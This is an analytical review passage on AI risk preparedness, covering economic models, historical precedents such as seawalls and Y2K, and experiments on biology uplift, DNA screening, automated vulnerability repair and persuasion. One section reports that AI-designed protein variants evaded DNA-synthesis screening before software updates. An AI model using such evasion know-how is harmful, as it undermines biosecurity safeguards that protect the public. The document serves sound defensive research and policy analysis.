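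Two other 2026 models deal with slowing development itself, which matters more for loss of control. Both start from an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI, developed at full speed, goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), danger grows so steeply with capability that three quarters of it comes in the second half of that progression. A month's delay would then help more late than early, as Amodei argued when he dismissed a pause in 2023. This result cannot confirm his view, though, because the model assumes the steep growth in danger.

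*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers what happens if countries restrain AI development while the supply of chips keeps growing. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve. After a one-year halt, developers would have four times the computing power and twice the research capacity they started with. Defenders would gain a year, but the next dangerous capability would arrive faster once work resumed. A halt that also limited the supply of chips would avoid much of this problem.

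### When both sides get better tools

In the models discussed so far, the attacker's tools improve while the defender only needs time. In cybersecurity, both sides may get the same AI. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

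Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N

provided neither side can find more than N. With ten flaws in total and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
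|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

An AI tool that triples both sides' discoveries from one to three more than doubles the danger. A second tool that triples them again, from three to nine, returns the danger to its original level. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can still exploit most of those it finds. As effort rises, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, leaving little to exploit.

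Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of ground invasions. A thinly spread army leaves gaps for an attacker to break through, while a large enough army can cover the whole front. Both results depend on the defender having a limited number of weak points to cover. A particular piece of software may meet that condition, but the range of pathogens someone could engineer probably does not, so the model is less reassuring about biological attacks.

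The software model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both used the same AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, but new code would add some and so help the attacker. It covers a single round and treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it.

Suppose instead that defenders repair only half the flaws they find. The attacker's usable total becomes A × (1 − D/2N). With ten flaws and equal effort, it rises from 0.95 when each side finds one to 3.75 when each finds five, and to 5 when each finds all ten. More investment in discovery by both sides therefore never favours the defender, and the later, defensive part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern depends on repair keeping up with discovery.

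*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate purchases. In its model, the defender invests first, and the attacker then decides whether an attack is worth the cost. Across 25,921 combinations of prices, the defender's best choice ranged from no extra investment to enough to deter the attack altogether. Deterrence was the best choice if either discovery or repair was cheap enough. In one case with middling prices, the defender's best choice was to invest in both, which cut the expected time that the system spent under the attacker's control from 0.5 to about 0.2 units. Attacking was still worthwhile, however, and one in three attacks succeeded.

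### Preventing losses or limiting them

Defenders also have to divide their money between preventing attacks and recovering from them. Economists call spending that lowers the chance of a loss *self-protection* and spending that lowers its size *self-insurance*, terms that come from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, avoidance and defence are mostly self-protection, and remedy is mostly self-insurance.

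Preventing attacks and limiting their damage can partly replace each other. Suppose a hospital faces a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Stricter access controls that halve the chance would save $500,000 a year on average. If the hospital already has backups that limit the damage to $2 million, the same controls would save only $100,000. Good access controls likewise make backups less valuable. But the hospital has to rely on prevention to avoid deaths, because backups cannot bring back a patient who died during the attack. It also needs ways to limit the damage from attacks that nobody can foresee or block.

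Buying insurance that pays for damage gives the hospital less reason to self-insure, meaning to limit that damage itself. It may give the hospital more reason to prevent attacks, but only if the insurer checks the hospital's precautions and rewards them with lower premiums, according to Ehrlich and Yin in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*. Bourgeon and Picard (2026) show in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* that bought insurance and self-insurance do not always replace each other when losses vary in size, as losses from cyberattacks do.

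Whole countries usually cannot buy insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the theory to an imaginary island that can build dikes against floods or stockpile food for flood years. Without dikes, the island floods every second year, so the islanders must save 100 pounds of food in every dry year to have 100 pounds in each flood year. Dikes six feet tall reduce flooding to every sixth year. Preventing floods therefore also reduces how much the islanders must save to recover from them, to 20 pounds in each of the five dry years.

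If separate departments manage the dikes and the stockpile, the food department evens out good and bad years, and the dike department then sees no loss left to prevent. It overlooks how much its dikes would save on food. Ihori and McGuire find that the island ends up with no dikes at all if it can stockpile at a fair price. A government could make a milder version of this mistake if one agency secured computer networks and another paid for recovery, each with its own budget.

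Floods do not choose their victims, but criminals do, so a plan that adds up savings hospital by hospital will overstate the country's gain.

### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates a total budget. When US agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

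In the model, one person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of a period, normally ten years, humanity either survives or does not. The risk depends on spending x:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person keeps spending until another dollar would be worth more to them as consumption than as a better chance of survival.

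The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of results.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
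|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

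More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP could eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best budget would be lower than in the baseline, because less money would remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

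The zeros come from low risk combined with ineffective spending. As a rough rule, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, the product is 0.3 and the best budget is zero. Someone who thinks the risk is that low would therefore need other reasons to spend, such as preventing fraud or smaller attacks, which the model leaves out.

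The model's weakest input is how much risk the money removes, a figure Jones chose without data because nobody has measured it. The model also cannot be used to decide what a government should buy, because it counts any spending that makes extinction less likely, whether on vaccine research, backup power or making AI follow human wishes. The model takes AI development as given, so it cannot be used to compare spending with slowing that development.

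The money would also be hard to spend well at short notice. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and a country cannot train enough security engineers or build enough vaccine plants in a few months to make good use of that much. The model does not account for such delays. Jones's estimate is a good argument against assuming that a small budget is enough, but it does not set out how to spend a larger one.

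### Choosing without a reliable forecast

All these models need inputs that nobody knows well. Planners usually settle on the most likely future and plan for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that this leads either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Robust Decision Making instead tests each plan against hundreds of plausible futures and looks for plans that do tolerably well in most of them.

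An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a decision. Without new defences, attacks cost a hospital 100 units a year once criminals have the capability. The hospital can afford one of two projects. Replacing its old equipment takes three years and then stops the attacks completely. Setting up offline backups takes six months and then prevents 80% of the damage. The table shows total losses over five years.

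| When criminals get the capability | Losses with new equipment | Losses with backups |
|---|---|---|
| After 4.2 years (f = 3) | 0 | 16 |
| After 2 years (f = 10) | 100 | 60 |
| After 6 months (a leak) | 250 | 90 |

A planner who trusts the slow forecast would buy the equipment. One who doubts every forecast would work out how much worse each project could be than the other in each possible future. The backups are at most 16 units worse, while the equipment could be 160 units worse, so the planner can choose the backups as the safer option without deciding how likely a leak is.

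The result still depends on which futures the planner considers and how far ahead they extend. Over fifteen years, replacing equipment does better in all three cases because the backups keep letting through a fifth of the damage. If the hospital could find the money, it would do best to install backups right away and start replacing equipment at the same time. Testing many futures is useful partly because it reveals such combinations. But the method cannot protect against a danger that nobody thought to include, and a plan that does tolerably in most futures may still fail in the one that ends in catastrophe. Mengesha accepts that prevention should keep priority for existential risks.

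Robust plans also need people to carry them out together. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger those actions. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Companies have reasons to resist, because they bear much of the cost of such preparation while its benefits are spread across society, and because a published trigger takes away their freedom to decide later.

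## What past preparations for disasters and new technologies show

Formal models depend on guesses about how well a defence will work, but after a real disaster investigators can measure the defences and count the losses. The tsunami that hit north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 is the most literal test of the wave comparison, because towns on that coast had been building walls against them for decades. Raby, Macabuag and colleagues (2015) write in *Implications of the 2011 Great East Japan Tsunami on sea defence design* that Japan had a reputation as the best-prepared nation on earth for such an event.

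### Japan's seawalls in 2011

The tsunami destroyed or badly damaged 190 km of the about 300 km of dikes along the coast of the three worst-hit prefectures, according to *Structural Measures against Tsunamis*, a World Bank note by Ishiwatari and Sagara. In many places the water was twice as high as the dike. Towns stayed dry where the wave was lower than the dike, as at Hirono in northern Iwate.

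The village of Fudai, with 3,000 people, owed its survival in the 2011 tsunami to a stubborn mayor. A 15.2-metre wave had wrecked the village in 1896, and in the early 1980s the mayor was convinced that another of that size would come. The village got a floodgate 15.5 metres high. The 2011 wave reached 20 metres and went over the gate, but the water did not reach the town centre. Geography also helped, because cliffs surround Fudai and a gate 200 metres wide could close the gap to the sea.

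Taro, further south, had suffered even more. A 15-metre wave killed 1,447 people in 1896, and a 7.6-metre wave killed 889 of its 2,950 residents in 1933. The village started building walls in 1934 with borrowed money and took more than three decades to finish. Its largest wall stood 10.65 metres above sea level, higher than the 1933 wave but lower than the 1896 one. In 2011 the tsunami swept over the wall and then destroyed it. At Otsuchi, a 15-metre wave hit a 9-metre wall, according to *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*.

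Japanese planners had mostly based the heights of sea walls on fairly recent tsunamis. After a tsunami from Chile struck in 1960, they first used that wave as the standard, then raised the standard to allow for other tsunamis in the previous 120 years. In southern Miyagi and Fukushima, they used predicted storm surges rather than tsunamis. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, the 2011 tsunami came over the protective wall and disabled the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling, which led to a major release of radioactive material.

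Even walls that failed often did some good. The tsunami wrecked Kamaishi's two-year-old, $1.5 billion breakwater, but Ishiwatari and Sagara report that the breakwater cut the wave's height by about 40% and delayed it by about six minutes, which gave people more time to reach high ground. Some dikes had extra protection against scouring, in which water pouring over the top digs away the ground behind. About 87% of these dikes were undamaged even though the sea went over them. Floodgates were less dependable. Some volunteer firefighters died while closing them, and some gates stayed open because the power failed or the operators were stuck in traffic.

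Japan now plans for two sizes of tsunami. Walls should keep out the kind that comes about once a century. For the kind that comes about once in a thousand years, engineers want the walls to remain standing when water goes over them, and rely on warnings and evacuation to save lives. Raby and colleagues credit warnings and well-rehearsed evacuation plans with keeping deaths in 2011 low relative to the destruction. A hospital could plan for AI-assisted attacks in the same way, by blocking the common ones and practising treating patients without computers in case a much worse one gets through.

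### Whether low walls made the damage worse

Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests*, compiled deaths and destroyed homes in the coastal municipalities of Iwate and Miyagi for the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. They tried several statistical methods and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included wave height, flooded area, population, coastal forest area and seawall height. For places not used to fit the model, its predictions of the share of homes destroyed were wrong by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 23.6 for guessing the overall average every time.

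Nateghi and colleagues then varied the wall height in the model while averaging over everything else. Predicted destruction was highest for walls about 5 metres high and fell for higher walls. Deaths followed a similar but weaker pattern. They suggest that low walls encouraged people to build in dangerous places, so more homes were in the way when the sea came over.

This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much anyone built behind the walls. The comparison between low walls and no walls is also weak. Only six places in the data had a seawall before 2011, so comparing towns with and without walls largely means comparing 2011 with earlier tsunamis, and the 2011 waves were the highest of the four tsunamis. The model adjusts for the year, but it has few cases for separating the effect of a low wall from that of the year. The evidence that high walls helped is better because most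 of it compares towns hit by the same tsunami.

Sawada and Aldrich, in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, studied 133 municipalities and found that death rates depended strongly on the height of the wave, the strength of social ties and support for Japan's long-ruling party. According to Nateghi and colleagues, that research found that seawalls did nothing to prevent deaths. This is compatible with walls protecting homes, because people, unlike houses, can flee a wave. In the random forest, too, wall height predicted deaths less well than it predicted destroyed homes. That is mild evidence against the idea that people behind walls felt too safe to leave.

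Two of the same researchers later helped to simulate the suspected effect of walls on building. *Hard-adaptive measures can increase vulnerability to storm surge and tsunami hazards* (Logan, Guikema and Bricker, 2018) combined a model of tsunamis with a model of how towns grow. In the simulation, walls drew homes into the danger zone and could leave the town more vulnerable over time, while greater awareness of the hazard reduced vulnerability. This shows how a wall could do harm, but not how often walls have done so. The simulation also makes the objection that modest defences create false security easier to test, because investigators can look for extra exposure. With AI, they could check whether a company that buys a new security tool then connects more of its machinery to the internet.

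### The Year 2000 repair

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, raises the opposite worry, that people prepared far too much. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The US official in charge, John Koskinen, put the worldwide cost of repairs at $200 billion, half of it spent in the United States (Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999)). Other estimates reached $500 billion. The date change caused hundreds of reported faults, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption.

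*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on Y2K preparations was necessary. The committee relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, which had convinced it that the threat was real. That is a good reason to think people were right to prepare, given what they knew, but it does not show how much damage the repairs prevented. One of the main fears was that embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts and other equipment, would fail. Experts had expected a failure rate of 2–3%, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

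The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) compares countries that prepared thoroughly with those that did not. Italy's national Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries did almost nothing, yet neither had notable trouble. Many small American businesses were unready, but few reported failures. Quiggin argues that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and fixed them then, with full repairs only for critical systems. He also thinks this was clear by mid-1999, because about a third of the failures should have happened by the end of that year and none had been reported in a critical system.

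The comparison between countries is weaker than it seems. Critics emphasised a report that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that this covered only the running costs of the co-ordinating body. The Senate committee found that countries that started late could use the tools and experience of earlier starters, and that multinational companies had repaired their own foreign sites. Some organisations switched to manual operation for the night, and others set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. The records of failures are also poor. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

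Quiggin replies that if copying was so cheap, Australia could have copied too and saved much of its A$12 billion. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have copied, since somebody had to develop the tools first. His argument is strongest for small businesses, where waiting seems to have worked, and weakest for large, old systems. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, and a software engineer replied that colleagues had found faults that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agrees that such systems needed repair. Leon Kappelman, who served on technical committees for the repair, guessed in Slate that 80–90% of the American money was well spent, but nobody has done the study that would settle it.

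Quiggin was one of the few public sceptics before 2000, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the officials who ran the repairs. His explanation of why almost everyone else went along is useful whoever is right. A manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke, while nobody expected to be punished for spending too much. Y2K also had a known fault and a fixed date. Koskinen recalled that 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998 and that probably half "weren't sure why they were there". By the next meeting, six months later, nearly all the countries attending had a serious national programme. Preparation for AI has no such date, and a hospital cannot finish the work by testing its systems.

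### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 arrived, scored countries on how well prepared they were for a pandemic, including their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation score was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Some other researchers found that countries with better scores had more deaths. By 2022, the index had failed most published tests, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

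The result depended partly on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). One possible reason is that the virus reached some rich, well-connected countries early, before they could use much of their capacity, and vaccines came later.

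It also depended on how countries counted their dead. A country with good laboratories records more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it can look worse than one that misses them. Rich countries also tend to have more old people, who were more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both while holding national income constant. The table shows how the association changed, measured 300 days after each country's first reported case.

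| Deaths used in the comparison | Difference in death rate for each 10% on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing records | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing records and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The final estimate is barely distinguishable from no effect, and the correction leaves out many differences between countries. But reported deaths were a misleading measure, so the early results did not show that preparation was useless. The association was stronger at 100 days, at 16% lower, so preparation may have helped most at the start. It was strongest for a separate score of the ability to detect outbreaks, which fits Toner's emphasis on early warning.

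A score measures the resources a country has, but its government can still fail to use them. The same would be true of an index that measured each country's AI safety staff or cyber defence budget. The pandemic result also suggests that such an index could easily mislead. A country that looks hard for AI-assisted fraud will report more of it, so working defences could appear to be failing.

### Nuclear weapons, encryption and worms

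Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case for resilience on earlier technologies and conclude that AI is more like the internet than like nuclear weapons.

The nuclear case partly supports doubts about controlling the spread of AI, since AI has nothing like enriched uranium for inspectors to control. Five states had tested nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them today. No one knows how many there would have been without the treaty, but even an imperfect restriction gave other countries a great deal of time over half a century. The case also counts somewhat against the claim that a single chokepoint is brittle, because control of enriched uranium held fairly well when nobody found an easy way round it.

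In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a built-in way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions. The restrictions were hard to enforce because anyone could copy the code, which could be as short as a few lines of text. Anyone can also copy an open-weight AI model, but not a model that a company keeps on its own computers.

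Encryption is also a favourable example for opponents of restriction because it is mainly a defensive tool. Restricting it made banks and their customers less safe. The same cannot be said of restricting an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen. Criminals also use encryption, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how much harm this has caused. The example therefore shows that the benefits were large, but not that the original fear was wrong.

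They mention two cases that fit their argument less neatly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Earlier, terrorists' use of dynamite had helped bring about wider FBI surveillance. Society can leave a dangerous product on sale and watch its users instead, but that also takes away some of people's freedom.

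For those who think society can adapt to AI, the history of the internet is the best evidence. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems and distributing repairs faster, and some began paying "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders also adopted automated testing tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. These tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the software they were testing.

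Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether AI calls for extraordinary measures when society has already absorbed superhuman tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers. The precedent is encouraging for large software companies, which have the staff to act on what the tools find. But fuzzers do only part of what AI can do. A fuzzer reports a crash, and a person must then work out whether an attacker could use it. An AI system that also writes the attack removes a step that used to take skill and time. Defenders' experience with such systems in 2026 is therefore a better test of society's defences than their experience with fuzzers.

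Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the precedent also includes a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the harm. Most of the improvements came after the attacks they were meant to stop. Society could tolerate learning this way because a shopping site can be back in a day or so. Even now, by their own account, schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. If decades of better tools and practices have not protected them, the same approach is unlikely to do so before the next dangerous capability spreads, unless someone pays for it and helps them use it.

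### Where the comparisons with AI break down

A writer's choice of precedents can determine the conclusion. Someone who started with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would be more hopeful about restriction than someone who started with encryption. The ozone treaty had advantages that AI controls lack, such as a small number of manufacturers and workable substitutes, but every precedent differs from AI in some such way. People who fear human extinction have no earlier case to cite, and this is not reassuring, because nobody would have survived to record one.

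When little goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether a defence worked or was never needed. Japan's seawalls are easier to judge than the Y2K repairs because the same tsunami hit towns with different walls. To judge the Y2K repairs, governments would have had to plan a comparison in advance, for example by recording which systems each organisation repaired and what went wrong with those it left alone. Quiggin complains that Australia's official account of its A$12 billion Y2K effort ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Governments that pay for defences against AI could collect such records from the start at little extra cost.

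Defences against AI may also have to be built much faster. Taro took more than thirty years to build its walls, and the Y2K repairs took about five. If open-weight models follow the frontier by about eight months, a defence against a particular AI capability may have to be ready in less time than many countries took to start work on Y2K. Taro had records of the waves that had struck it, and the mayor of Fudai could plan for the worst of them. A hospital has no such record for AI, and the most capable past systems are a poor guide to how capable the next ones will be.

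Criminals, unlike tsunamis or the two-digit dates behind the Y2K bug, study defences and adapt to them, so a defence against them can wear out even if the technology stands still. But police can arrest criminals, and a thief who expects to be caught or to earn too little may not try, while a tsunami can't be deterred. For both reasons, the worms are a closer guide to AI misuse than the seawalls are. They are a poor guide to loss of control, because the people who wrote worms risked prison, a threat that may not deter an AI system.

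## Experiments on attacks and defences

Experimenters can set up the comparison that the Y2K repairs lacked by randomly choosing who gets a tool or a warning. Researchers have done this in studies of laboratory work and political persuasion. They tested DNA screening with dangerous orders they had prepared and software repair with flaws they had planted, then counted how many each defence caught.

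### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. But biosecurity specialists often cite a lack of practical skill as a barrier to amateurs making a pathogen.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without an instructor on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with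 safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a trial with only nine successes in total was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered beginners slightly or more than doubled their chances, but it probably did not make them ten times as likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping.

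In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could work out on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 then succeeded in the lab, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. The higher figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since the people who got past the bad advice were probably more able. Even so, practical skill looks like a lower barrier than it first did, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

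AI seems to help beginners most with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgement on experience rather than measurement, but the reanalysis suggests the same.

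Trials of newer models have not settled the matter. The AI company Reflection gave beginners five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it was small, one result was far from the rest, and there was no comparison group working without AI. Reflection has only recently begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

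Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, by then anyone could download a model roughly as good as those in the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, and attributes the lack of such trials more to a shortage of skilled staff than of money. It also advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

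### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still has to obtain the DNA for it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check requests against known hazards. Before a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to write alternative genetic codes for a known toxin and sent them to four of these companies. The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all of the sequences passed.

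*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) then reported a much larger test. The researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and screening software missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers and the screening companies updated the software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported.

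WBHM describes the fix as quick, but two years passed between the first test and publication. Some of the secrecy was deliberate. The biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council saw the early paper at the workshop and told the team they probably should not distribute it. This gave the companies time to work on the gap before most potential attackers heard of it, a small example of Toner's adaptation buffer.

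How much the remaining 3% matters depends on what happens after the software flags an order. If the customer can try again, a small gap may be enough to get a dangerous sequence through. But the sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed proteins would be harmful. The 97% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers had to predict which variants were most dangerous.

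Screening also starts from proteins already known to be hazardous. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert calls predicting new ones a significant future challenge. Attackers' tools have also improved since the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on tasks that include evading DNA screening. The update would have to be tested against those agents to show that it still catches 97%.

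### Finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, calls it the largest competition to date for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Each successful task cost about $152. The share of planted flaws that the systems found had more than doubled since the semifinal a year earlier.

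The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, an older language that much basic software still uses. The maintainers of one C program found and repaired its flaw themselves during the competition, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools for both sides end up helping defenders only if repair keeps pace with discovery. In the competition, the systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. At that repair rate, the number of flaws an attacker can use peaks at about three as both sides improve, then falls to two once they find everything. The systems repaired only 61% of the real flaws, which would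 make the number peak at about four and hardly fall. Eighteen real flaws are too few for a firm estimate, but C programs could evidently stay exposed while Java programs became safer.

No attacker took part in the final, and no team had to persuade a hospital to install a repair. The final took place in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so its results are a historical baseline. The competition's tools are still in use. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that one of them, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. The foundation has formed a group to develop such tools and provide them cheaply to open-source maintainers.

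### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

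| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners also largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well.

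In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

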